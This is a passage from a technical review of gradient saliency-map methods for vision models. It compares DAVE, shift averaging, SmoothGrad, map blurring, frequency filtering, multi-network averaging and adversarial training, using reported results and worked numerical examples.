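Shifts can help here because they move the object relative to the cells. If the image moves by 16 pixels, an edge that lay on the boundary of a cell now lies in the middle of one. When the shifted image's map is moved back to line up with the original, its cell boundaries fall halfway between those of the first map, so the combined map can change every 16 pixels instead of every 32.

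Jitter-CAM is a precedent for moving maps back and combining them, but it does this to add detail to activation maps, which have too little. Pixel gradients have almost the opposite problem, because they have fine detail that depends on the position of the image. Jitter-CAM's better resolution is therefore not evidence that the same approach improves attribution in pixel gradients.

### How DAVE works

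A vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and applies the same weights to the pixels of every patch. This is a convolution with a 16-pixel kernel and a stride of 16, so the patch grid serves as the sampling grid. The shared weights can give the gradient a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

Wróbel and colleagues designed DAVE to remove such patterns. It computes a map in five steps:

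1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Mirror the image with a probability of one half, rotate it by up to 20 degrees in either direction, and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height with wrapped edges.
3. Run the network and backpropagate from the class score while holding the attention weights, normalization statistics and activation gates constant.
4. Undo the spatial changes on the resulting map.
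5. Repeat this 50 times, average the maps and multiply the average by the original image.

The third step drops part of the gradient. Many layers of a transformer multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input. For a single value, such a layer computes g(x) · x, and its derivative is

g(x) + g′(x) · x.

For a layer that computes g(x) · x, DAVE keeps the derivative's first term, g(x), and drops the second, which describes how g(x) would change. Suppose g(x) = x and the input is 3. The output is 9 and the derivative is 6, but DAVE keeps only 3. Multiplying that by the input gives 9, the same as the output, whereas gradient times input gives 18. The term DAVE keeps describes what the layer did with this input rather than how sensitive the layer is to a change. Wróbel and colleagues argue that the dropped term can amplify unstable fine detail.

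The noise is also a substantial ingredient. For ordinary transformers, Wróbel and colleagues replace the image x by

(1 − t) x + √(1 − (1 − t)²) ε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and t is a random number between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the network receives the image at half strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the pixel values also have a standard deviation of 1, three quarters of the variance is then noise.

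### DAVE's scores

Wróbel and colleagues used two localization tests on ImageNet photographs. The grid test places four images in a grid and measures the share of positive importance that falls in the target image's cell. They used 500 grids, and a uniform map would score 25 percent. The box test measures the share that falls inside boxes people had drawn around the object.

The tests used four transformers with the same basic design but different training. The table compares DAVE with SmoothGrad and with the best of the other methods. These methods (AttnLRP, Chefer-LRP and LeGrad) are designed for transformers and don't use shifted copies of the image.

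| Test and network | SmoothGrad | Best rival | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ViT-B | 34.3% | 58.4% (AttnLRP) | 60.2% |
| Grid, DeiT-B | 30.2% | 55.5% (Chefer-LRP) | 63.5% |
| Grid, DeiT-III-B | 31.5% | 53.8% (AttnLRP) | 65.8% |
| Grid, DINO | 33.1% | 50.0% (Chefer-LRP) | 51.3% |
| Box, ViT-B | 56.0% | 80.8% (Chefer-LRP) | 78.6% |
| Box, DeiT-B | 60.8% | 79.6% (Chefer-LRP) | 82.2% |
| Box, DeiT-III-B | 68.1% | 81.9% (Chefer-LRP) | 82.4% |
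| Box, DINO | 70.9% | 82.3% (LeGrad) | 83.4% |

DAVE beat SmoothGrad by a wide margin on the grid test and by a smaller one on the box test. It beat the best competing method in seven of eight comparisons and lost the other, the box test on ViT-B, by 2.2 points. Some of the winning margins are only about a point, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

Wróbel and colleagues also deleted pixels from least to most important and tracked the class probability. A map does well in this version of the deletion test if the probability stays high as more pixels are deleted. DAVE's curves were the flattest on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B.

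As an example of stability, the DAVE paper compares maps of an image before and after rotating it by 5 degrees and moving it 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically, which changes its alignment with the 16-pixel patches. DAVE highlighted the same features in both versions, while AttnLRP and LeGrad did not. The paper reports no score for how well maps of shifted images agree, although such stability is a main reason for the averaging.

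### How much of DAVE's gain comes from the shifts?

DAVE and gradient times input both multiply by the image, so that step cannot explain DAVE's lead over gradient times input, which scored only 30 to 33 percent on the grid test. The difference must come from the spatial averaging, the noise, dropping the gradient term, or some combination of these.

Wróbel and colleagues show the map as they add these steps one at a time. In their example images, grid patterns remain after they drop the gradient term and fade once they add spatial averaging. They give no scores for the intermediate maps, so the examples support the claim that averaging removes the pattern, but not that it improves localization.

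A comparison with AttnLRP suggests that most of the gain does not require averaging. On the grid test with ViT-B, gradient times input scored 32.7 percent and DAVE scored 60.2 percent. AttnLRP, which changes the rules of the backward pass and does not average over transformed copies, scored 58.4 percent.

Tests on B-cos transformers come closer to isolating the averaging. These networks are built so that, for a given image, they act as a linear function whose weights serve as an explanation. Their built-in explanation therefore already omits the part of the gradient that DAVE drops, and DAVE mainly adds the averaging:

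| Network | Grid test: built-in | Grid test: DAVE | Box test: built-in | Box test: DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos transformer | 79.7% | 84.0% | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| B-cos transformer with convolutions before the patches | 87.7% | 88.4% | 75.6% | 79.6% |

The averaging added 0.8 to 9.1 points. It helped less in the network that begins with convolutions, which fits the idea that averaging corrects for a coarse patch grid. But the averaging also included noise, so even these gains do not come entirely from the spatial changes.

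DAVE's default settings combine shifts with rotations and mirror images, but Wróbel and colleagues don't test each separately, so the effect of shifts alone is unknown. They chose the range of rotations by measuring how much rotation changed the predicted probabilities on 6,000 photographs, and they report no such check for shifts.

Fifty random samples also cannot cover all 256 alignments between the image and the patches, so a pattern fixed to the grid would typically keep about a seventh of its strength.

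### An averaging mode that can be switched off

*Playing the Network Backward* allows a more direct comparison because it reports results under the same settings with and without its optional spatial averaging.

The underlying method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. For example, suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a unit whose output is 3. The standard setting gives positive contributions a total weight of 2 and negative ones a total of 1. The first two inputs then share 2 · 3 = 6 in the ratio 3 to 1, receiving 4.5 and 1.5, and the third receives −3, so the total is still 3.

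A temperature setting makes this division sharper or more even. At a temperature of 0.5, the method squares the contributions before dividing, so the two positive inputs share their 6 in the ratio 9 to 1. A sharper division concentrates the map on fewer pixels.

In the averaging mode, the method computes maps for 50 randomly transformed copies of the image, reverses the transformations on the maps and averages the results. It rotates the copies by up to 10 degrees, shifts them by up to 5 percent of the image's width and height, and mirrors each with a probability of one half. It adds no noise. The shifts reach about 11 pixels in either direction, enough to produce every alignment with the 16-pixel patches.

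The main test used ViT-B/16 and 565 photographs with exact outlines of the objects. Two scores measure localization. One is the share of importance inside the outline, and the other is the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels inside it. Two more scores, for which lower is better, measure how the class score falls as the test replaces parts of the image with the image's mean value, starting with the most important. *Pixel flipping* replaces about 520 pixels at a time, and the table gives the average class score over roughly the first fifth of the pixels. *Patch removal* replaces squares of 39 by 39 pixels.

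| Setting | Importance inside outline | Top 1,000 pixels inside outline | Pixel flipping | Patch removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.509 → 0.520 | 0.699 → 0.752 | 6.97 → 7.72 | 4.85 → 4.86 |
| Tuned for localization | 0.711 → 0.711 | 0.788 → 0.842 | 7.48 → 7.82 | 5.11 → 5.08 |
| Tuned for removal tests | 0.549 → 0.557 | 0.741 → 0.791 | 6.78 → 7.69 | 4.81 → 4.82 |

In each cell, the first number is without averaging and the second is with it. In all three settings, averaging placed about 5 percentage points more of the top pixels on the object, but barely changed the total importance inside the outline and made pixel-flipping scores worse. The plain gradient scored 8.08 in the standard setting, so averaging removed about two thirds of the method's lead over the plain gradient there.

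The same pattern appeared on 2,743 examples from Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs with outlined objects. In the standard setting, the share of top pixels on the object rose from 0.489 to 0.534, while the pixel flipping score worsened from 2.67 to 3.06. The patch removal result again hardly changed.

Since patch removal depends only on the total importance in each square, its stable scores suggest that averaging does not much alter how the method ranks large areas. Averaging does change the ranking of pixels within and near those areas. The averaged map's top pixels fall on the object more often, but removing them lowers the class score less.

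Herdt and colleagues' explanation for convolutional networks may also apply here. If a transformer depends more on some positions within a patch than on others, a single map can show this, but an averaged map hides it. Another possible explanation is that rotations require interpolation, which blurs each map before averaging. Testing whole-pixel shifts without rotations would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

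The worse pixel flipping scores are consistent with DAVE's good results in its own deletion test because the two tests remove pixels in opposite orders. Wróbel and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, so a map could do well by ranking the background below the object. Pixel flipping removes the most important pixels first, so its scores depend on the exact order of the top-ranked pixels.

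The paper measures stability only under random changes in pixel values. In the standard setting, averaging reduced the mean change in the map from 0.120 to 0.115 but raised the largest change from 0.166 to 0.170. This paper, too, does not measure stability under image shifts, which averaging should improve most directly.

### DAVE with the shifts turned off

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests DAVE on the same transformer, using 50 validation photographs, one per class, to choose among 54 combinations of settings. The combinations varied the number of samples (25 or 50), the maximum rotation (0, 10 or 20 degrees), the maximum shift (0, 5 or 10 percent) and the noise level (three values). All of them kept the random mirror images.

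The combination with 50 samples, the strongest noise, no rotation and no shifts ranked first for both localization and the removal tests. The settings chosen in a separate search on Pascal VOC also had no rotations or shifts. So the versions of DAVE in the final comparison did no spatial averaging except over mirror images.

This is fairly weak evidence against a large benefit from shifts in these tests. The first search used only 50 images, and the paper doesn't report how much lower the combinations with shifts scored, so they may have done almost as well. Localization and removal scores also don't directly measure whether a map stays the same when the image moves.

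Even the tuned DAVE did poorly in this study. It placed 0.491 of its importance inside the objects' outlines, compared with 0.517 for SmoothGrad and 0.644 for AttnLRP. Its pixel flipping score of 7.37 was also worse than SmoothGrad's 7.02. In the tests by Wróbel and colleagues, however, DAVE had beaten SmoothGrad on every network.

Several differences could contribute to the reversal. Wróbel and colleagues counted only positive importance, while the later study counted absolute values, so strong negative values in the background would lower DAVE's score only in the later study. The later study also used different trained weights for the transformer, and outlines instead of boxes and grids. It names the published software it used for most of the rival methods but none for DAVE, so its version of DAVE may differ from the original. DAVE's ranking evidently depends on such choices, which makes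 it harder to attribute its original scores to any one step.

### What is missing for convolutional networks

None of these experiments averages the plain input gradient of a convolutional network over shifts of the whole image. Herdt and colleagues average inside the network, and DAVE's published tests use only transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* applies its basic method to the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but uses its averaging mode only on the transformer ViT-B/16.

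The transformer results may not apply to ResNets. These transformers sample the pixels once, in steps of 16, while a ResNet halves its grid five times. The one-pixel shifts that remove a ResNet's finest pattern need no interpolation and hardly change the picture, so averaging over them could avoid some of the blurring that may have made the averaged transformer maps worse.

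## How does averaging over shifts compare with adding noise, blurring and filtering?

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A blur averages neighbouring values of the finished map, and a frequency filter removes the map's fine detail. Other methods average over separately trained networks or change how the network is trained. These methods address different causes of instability. Averaging over shifts changes how the image lines up with the sampling grid, which none of the others do.

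### Adding noise

SmoothGrad computes

S(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + z_k),

where each z_k adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They found that 10 to 20 percent gave clear maps that kept the structure of the image, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Similar settings are still in use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 samples and a σ of 0.1.

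Smilkov and colleagues suspected that derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. To check, they gradually added a faint noise pattern (σ = 0.01) to a photograph and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives changed considerably relative to the largest one in the map, although the images looked identical and the network classified them all correctly. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background.

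They had no measure of whether the maps were more accurate and acknowledged that the improvement could have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up a related kind of map, still calls it uncertain whether the removed noise encodes real features of the model.

The signed version of SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed score, for much the same reason that the shift average is the gradient of F. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + z) over all possible noise z. Changing one pixel of x changes the same pixel of every noisy copy by the same amount, so

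∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + z).

This step still holds with ReLUs and max pooling, because their gradients are undefined only at switching points, which random noise hits with probability zero, and the slopes near those points are bounded. With a finite number of samples, S is the exact gradient of the average score over those noisy copies.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand it as a series, and find that it equals the plain gradient plus terms that contain higher derivatives and σ. But for a smooth function, these extra terms are what does the smoothing. In the earlier one-pixel example, the derivative was 1 + 10 cos(1000x). Adding up the series multiplies the ripple by

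1 − (1000σ)²/2 + (1000σ)⁴/8 − … = exp(−(1000σ)²/2).

With σ = 0.003, this factor is 0.011. The derivative, which ranged from −9 to 11, now stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

The series also describes a ReLU network poorly, because the network's higher derivatives are zero except at the switching points, where they do not exist. Seo and colleagues cite theorems that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but a network can closely match a function's values and still have very different derivatives. The proof above does not depend on the series.

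### What noise can and cannot reach

Averaging over noisy copies softens the jumps that ReLUs cause, because noise can switch the ReLUs on or off. In Azulay and Weiss's row of seven pixels, moving the bright pixel by one place raised the sum of the derivatives from 0 to 16. If the bright pixel has the value 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, each of the two units just below the threshold switches on in about 12 percent of noisy copies. After the shift, the active unit switches off just as often. The average sums are then about 3.7 before the shift and 14.1 after it, so the jump is smaller but still large.

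Noise can also change which value wins a max pooling window, but it cannot change which values compete. For the row (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0), noise of 10 percent of the range has a σ of 0.3:

```
                    original position          shifted, then moved back

plain gradient      1     0     1     0        1     1     0     0
SmoothGrad          0.59  0.41  0.59  0.41     1     1     0     0
```

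In the original position, 2.9 shares a window with 3 and becomes the larger value in 41 percent of the noisy copies. After the shift, it shares a window with 0.1 and is practically always larger. SmoothGrad raises the cosine similarity between the two maps from 0.5 to about 0.70. Averaging the plain gradient over both positions gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) from either starting position, because the average includes both ways of dividing the row into windows.

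A strided linear layer shows the limit of SmoothGrad most clearly. The two-by-two kernel from Herdt and colleagues gives the same gradient for every image, so all noisy copies produce the same map, whatever the noise level and number of samples. In the rows that contain the −1s:

```
                            original position        shifted, then moved back

plain gradient              1    -1    1    -1       -1   1    -1   1
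SmoothGrad                  1    -1    1    -1       -1   1    -1   1
average over four shifts    0.5  0.5   0.5  0.5      0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
```

SmoothGrad leaves the checkerboard intact, and a one-pixel shift still reverses the sign of half the derivatives. In a deeper network, noise changes which units pass the gradient back, but each unit still passes it through the same kernel at the same place in the frame, so averaging over noise does not smooth out the pattern.

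Shift averaging, by contrast, is less effective than adding noise at removing random ripple in the derivative. If each shifted copy had its own random ripple, averaging over four copies would only halve it, while adding a little noise would almost remove it. DAVE combines the two methods.

Like shift averaging, SmoothGrad describes a different function from f, and the noise is not small for the image as a whole. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and noise of 15 percent on each one moves the image 15 percent of the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The network may respond quite differently to the noisy copies, so comparing f with its average over them is as useful as it is for shifts.

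### Blurring the finished map

Blurring a saliency map needs no extra runs of the network. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele used their grid localization test to evaluate Gaussian blurring of maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The kernels were 9 to 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the kernel width.

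On VGG19, both kinds of map localized the target much better after blurring, and wider kernels gave higher scores. With the widest kernel, integrated gradients at the input pixels outperformed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. On ResNets, only integrated gradients improved in this way.

They also checked whether a map and Grad-CAM did well on the same images, by correlating the two sets of localization scores:

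| Map and network | Correlation without blur | Highest correlation with blur | Kernel width at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 129 pixels |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 129 pixels |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 65 pixels |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 65 pixels |

Part of the gain in localization comes from positive and negative values cancelling. Suppose the target cell contains contributions of 5, −3, 4 and −2, and another cell contains 3, −4, 2 and −3. The target has 9 of the 14 units of positive importance, so its score is 64 percent. A blur that averages over each whole cell gives 1 everywhere in the target and −0.5 everywhere in the other cell. The target then has all the positive importance, and its score rises to 100 percent.

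Rao and colleagues see this cancellation as informative. In a piecewise linear network, the products of gradient and input add up to the score, apart from the layers' bias terms, so their sum over a region estimates the region's total contribution. This argument does not apply to the plain gradient, which Rao and colleagues did not blur.

They attribute the weak results on ResNets to batch normalization, a step that centres the values inside the network around zero. This step makes the sign of a contribution nearly random and moves much of the evidence into the layers' constants, which gradient times input ignores. To test this, they blurred maps from a VGG19 with batch normalization and again found no systematic improvement for gradient times input.

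Blurring also moves importance to places where it does not belong. The 129-pixel kernel moves about 30 percent of the importance of a point 16 pixels inside a cell's border into the neighbouring cell. In a version of the grid test where the other cells could not affect the score, all the importance in the unblurred maps was in the right place. Blurring moved some of it across the borders and slightly lowered the maps' scores.

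Rao and colleagues compared the 129-pixel blur with SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet18. For SmoothGrad, they used 15 noisy samples and the best noise level between 1 and 30 percent. The blur localized significantly better in every case except gradient times input on ResNet18.

A blur reduces only the instability under shifts that is finer than the blur itself. It treats every position alike, so the difference between two blurred maps is the blurred difference between the originals. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by exp(−2π²s²/P²). The 9-pixel kernel almost completely removes a two-pixel alternation but leaves 91 percent of a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels. The 129-pixel kernel removes both patterns, along with all real detail of similar size.

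Blurring a saliency map cannot restore importance that is absent from the gradient. In Azulay and Weiss's example, the gradient before the shift was zero at every pixel, so blurring the map leaves it zero everywhere. Adding noise or shifting the image can reveal the bright pixel because both run the network on other inputs.

### Filtering out fine detail

A low-pass filter splits a map into waves, removes those finer than a chosen cut-off and recombines the rest. Muzellec and colleagues call their version FORGrad. For each combination of network and saliency method, they try a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one with the highest average faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then report results on another 1,280 photographs.

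These are the faithfulness scores before and after filtering:

| Map | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad (the variance of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.14 |

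On ResNet50, filtering the plain gradient helped more than adding noise did (0.27 against 0.23), and combining the two scored much higher than either alone. This fits the idea that adding noise leaves the grid pattern, which the filter then removes. Filtering was also much faster, taking 0.89 seconds to make maps for 100 images, compared with 0.78 for the plain gradient and 46.6 for SmoothGrad. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, scored higher still at 0.41 but took 626 seconds.

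The gains on the vision transformer were mostly small. Muzellec and colleagues suggest this is because transformers lack max pooling and strides. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a transformer's patches also form a sampling grid.

Using new photographs for the final test guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the first set. But the same faithfulness score was used to choose the cut-off and to test it, so the cut-off could still suit that score in particular. A second measure correlates a map's importance values with the drop in the model's score when random sets of pixels are removed. It hardly changed for the plain gradient (0.40 before and 0.39 after).

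Muzellec and colleagues checked whether either measure favours smooth maps in general by scoring 1,000 maps with a single smooth spot in a random place and 1,000 with the same values scattered over the image. The faithfulness score slightly favoured the scattered maps (0.041 against −0.018), so smoothness alone does not explain the filter's gains. The second measure strongly favoured the scattered maps (0.31 against 0.14), which may have hidden a benefit of filtering. Because the spots were placed at random, neither result rules out a preference for smooth maps centred on the object.

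The best cut-off can be very low. In one example, it was 10 cycles per image for gradient times input. On a 224-pixel image, this cut-off removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels, so it removes far more than just the two-pixel checkerboard.

A low-pass filter also removes fine patterns and keeps coarse ones, whatever their source. If a score responds to fine stripes in any position, the filter erases its alternating gradient, while shift averaging preserves it. A filter with a high cut-off keeps coarse grid patterns that averaging over enough shifts would remove.

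### Does a filtered gradient still predict the score?

Muzellec and colleagues argue that the fine detail is uninformative because a filtered gradient still predicts how the score changes. They used the gradient's linear approximation to predict the score after small changes to the image, and measured the error for different cut-offs and sizes of change. Filtering the gradient raised the error only a little, much less than replacing it with zeros, random numbers or a shuffled copy of itself.

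The outcome of such a test depends on the direction of the change. Suppose the gradient at two neighbouring pixels is (3, 1), and the filter replaces both values with their mean, giving (2, 2). If both pixels get brighter by 0.1, both gradients predict a rise of 0.4. If the first gets brighter by 0.1 and the second darker by 0.1, the original gradient predicts a rise of 0.2 and the filtered one predicts no change. When a change is perfectly smooth, the fine part of the gradient doesn't affect the prediction, whether or not it is accurate.

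Muzellec and colleagues vary the size of the changes but do not state their direction. They probably did not brighten every pixel equally. If they had, only the sum of the derivatives would have mattered, and shuffling does not alter that sum, so the shuffled-gradient control would have done as well as the original gradient.

The changes also seem unlikely to have been independent noise at every pixel. Such noise would give fine and coarse waves equal weight, so removing most of a gradient's strength should have made the predictions much worse. The results would be easier to explain if the changes were mostly smooth, or if the filter removed only a small part of the gradient's strength.

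The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the fine detail adds little to predictions for the kind of change tested. Showing that the network does not depend on fine detail would also require testing fine changes, such as a faint checkerboard in several positions. In the stride example, the checkerboard in the gradient predicts the effect of such changes exactly.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

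Stability can also mean that two networks trained for the same task produce similar maps. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet50s, each on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the networks' maps for the same test images, with and without SmoothGrad (100 samples, 15 percent noise).

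Two measures compare the saliency maps. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical maps. The other measure takes the 500 most important pixels in each map and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Networks compared | SSIM | Overlap of top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training images | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
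| Two ResNet50s, different training procedures | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

In the first comparison, the overlap between two maps was low, at about 57 of their top 500 pixels. Adding noise roughly doubled it, to about 109.

Ye and Farnia also prove an upper limit on how much a map can change when one training image changes, and this limit falls as σ rises. They prove another upper limit on how far SmoothGrad can move from the plain gradient, and this one grows in proportion to σ. In their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the difference between the two networks' maps fell steadily with more noise, while the distance from the plain gradient rose.

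A smaller difference between the maps can be misleading, because noise can also shrink the values in the maps themselves. If both maps were zero everywhere, the difference between them would be zero, but they would contain no information. The top-500 overlap is better evidence because it depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the plain gradient, which differs from faithfulness to what the prediction depends on. Moving away from the plain gradient is a loss if the goal is to measure local sensitivity, but may be a gain if the plain gradient is a poor guide to what the prediction depends on. They recommend less smoothing to find out why a particular network made a mistake, and more to learn about the subject of the images.

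The same trade-off applies to shift averaging, which also produces a map that differs from the plain gradient. Shift averaging could raise or lower agreement between networks. Two ResNet50s have the same sampling grids, so part of their agreement may come from grid patterns that shift averaging would remove.

### Variation that smoothing leaves behind

Networks trained on the same images can differ because training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18s on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and got accuracies from 87.4 to 89.1 percent.

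For each test image, Woerl and colleagues divided the overall size of the networks' average map by the overall size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means the variation between networks is larger than what their maps have in common. The average ratio was 0.589 for the plain gradient, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.26 between the maps of two networks. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.681, or a similarity of about 0.32.

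Most of that small improvement probably did not come from the noise. SmoothGrad was applied to integrated gradients, which had a ratio of 0.695 without it. On Imagenette, adding noise barely changed VGG19's ratio (0.725 without noise and 0.724 with it) and lowered ResNet101's from 0.577 to 0.470. On CIFAR-10 it helped, raising ResNet101's ratio from 0.744 to 0.878. These comparisons are approximate because the two methods were tested on subsets of different sizes.

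In a separate comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio for the plain gradient from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the training images also matters. In small networks trained on FashionMNIST, adding either ReLUs or max pooling lowered the ratio considerably.

Averaging the maps of many networks reduces the variation. With 30 networks, the ratio rises by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. This is useful for research into what distinguishes the classes, for example in medical images, where the network is only a tool. It is not suitable for explaining a decision by one particular network, because the 30 networks may rely on different features and each map may be accurate for its own network. Adding noise or averaging over shifts should not be expected to remove such differences.

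### Changing the training

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (March 2026) change the network instead of the map. They first use adversarial training, which trains the network on images with tiny alterations chosen to cause the largest error. They then add a block near the start of the network that blurs the feature maps, mixes them and adds the result to the unblurred originals.

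They measured how well the plain gradient holds steady when the class scores hardly change. For nearby images with the same predicted class, they divided the relative change in the map by the change in the scores, so lower values are better. Another measure, ROAD, removes the most important pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings. A higher ROAD value means a larger loss of accuracy. These are the results for ResNet18 on Imagenette:

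| Training | Accuracy | Map change relative to score change | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial with feature-map blur | 66.6% | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps less stable by this measure, and the blur brought them almost back to the level of the ordinary network. Under random pixel noise, however, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the blur made them more stable still. But accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on Imagenette and from 90.9 to 80.8 percent on CIFAR-10.

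The effect of the blur itself is uncertain. Bhusal and colleagues used a three-by-three Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation, by their formula, is about 34 pixels for a 224-pixel image. Its nine weights are therefore almost equal, so it is nearly identical to the mean filter they tested separately. Yet the network with the mean filter scored 2.52 on the stability measure, and the one with the Gaussian scored 2.77. This gap is larger than the Gaussian's improvement from 2.88 to 2.77, so differences between training runs may account for much of the result.

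They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the added blur. The average ratings for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. These ratings measure plausibility, and the maps came from three different networks.

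The block leaves the input to some strided layers unblurred and keeps the unblurred features alongside the blurred ones, so the sampling grids remain. Bhusal and colleagues did not test the maps under image shifts.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it averages or changes | What it removes | What it can erase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift averaging | Gradients at N positions of the image | Patterns fixed to the sampling grid, if the shifts cover its alignments | Real dependence on position | N forward and backward passes |
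| SmoothGrad | Gradients of n noisy copies | Fluctuations caused by small changes in pixel values | Sensitivity that exists only near the original image | n forward and backward passes, often 20 to 50 |
| Blurring the map | Neighbouring values in one map | Detail finer than the blur | Small features, sharp borders and nearby opposite signs | One pass and a blur |
| Frequency filter | Nothing; discards the finest waves in one map | All detail above the cut-off | Real dependence on fine texture | One pass and a filter, after choosing a cut-off |
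| Averaging over networks | Maps from separately trained networks | Variation from random starting weights and image order | What is particular to one network | Training every network |
| Adversarial training with feature-map blur | Feature maps inside a retrained network | Some sensitivity to small pixel changes | Accuracy, and the original network's behaviour | Retraining, then one pass per map |

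## Do smoothed maps show what the prediction depends on?

Some researchers regard the grid patterns in gradient maps as artefacts that hide the features a network uses, but others object that the patterns are facts about the network, which smoothing hides.

### The case for each view

A grid pattern changes when the picture moves by a pixel. If the network still gives the same class nearly the same score, the picture's alignment with the grid can hardly be the reason for the prediction, which suggests that the pattern is an artefact. Muzellec and colleagues also found the pattern in untrained networks, so it need not reflect anything a network has learned.

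The opposite view is that an accurate derivative doesn't need correcting. If one pixel has a large derivative and its neighbour has none, a slight change to the first will affect the network's output more than the same change to the second. Someone looking for the smallest change that alters a prediction needs this detail. The smoothest maps of Herdt and colleagues also had the worst deletion scores, as one would expect if the networks do rely on some positions more than others.

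Both arguments can be sound at once. Suppose a layer adds up the even-numbered columns of a row, counting from 0, and ignores the others. The picture is a bright block two pixels wide:

```
                    original position       shifted right, then moved back

pixel values        0  0  5  5  0  0        0  0  5  5  0  0
derivatives         1  0  1  0  1  0        0  1  0  1  0  1
```

The score is 5 in both positions because the layer always reads one of the two bright pixels. Blacking out the left bright pixel lowers the score to 0 in the original position but leaves it at 5 after the shift. The plain gradient predicts both results. The average of the two gradients is ½ at every pixel, so it wrongly predicts a fall of 2.5 in both positions.

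But someone who wants to know what the layer responds to in the scene would want the map to highlight the whole block. The plain gradient multiplied by the pixel values highlights only half of it, and which half depends on where the camera was pointed. The averaged gradient highlights both halves equally.

Plain gradients and smoothed maps therefore serve partly different purposes. The plain gradient shows how the score for one exact image responds to a tiny change in a single pixel. A smoothed map is meant to show which features the decision depends on across slightly different images, such as the same scene shifted by one pixel.

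They conflict when the alignment matters. If a line one pixel wide replaces the block, the score is 5 when the line falls on an even column and 0 when it falls on an odd one. The derivatives are the same as before, so the averaged map assigns the line 2.5 whether the score is 5 or 0. The grid pattern therefore determines the score for thin objects, though it is incidental for wide ones. The network's weights alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

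### Importance on uninformative pixels

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tried to refute the view that noisy maps accurately show what a prediction depends on. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch gave no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed. The network's gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch.

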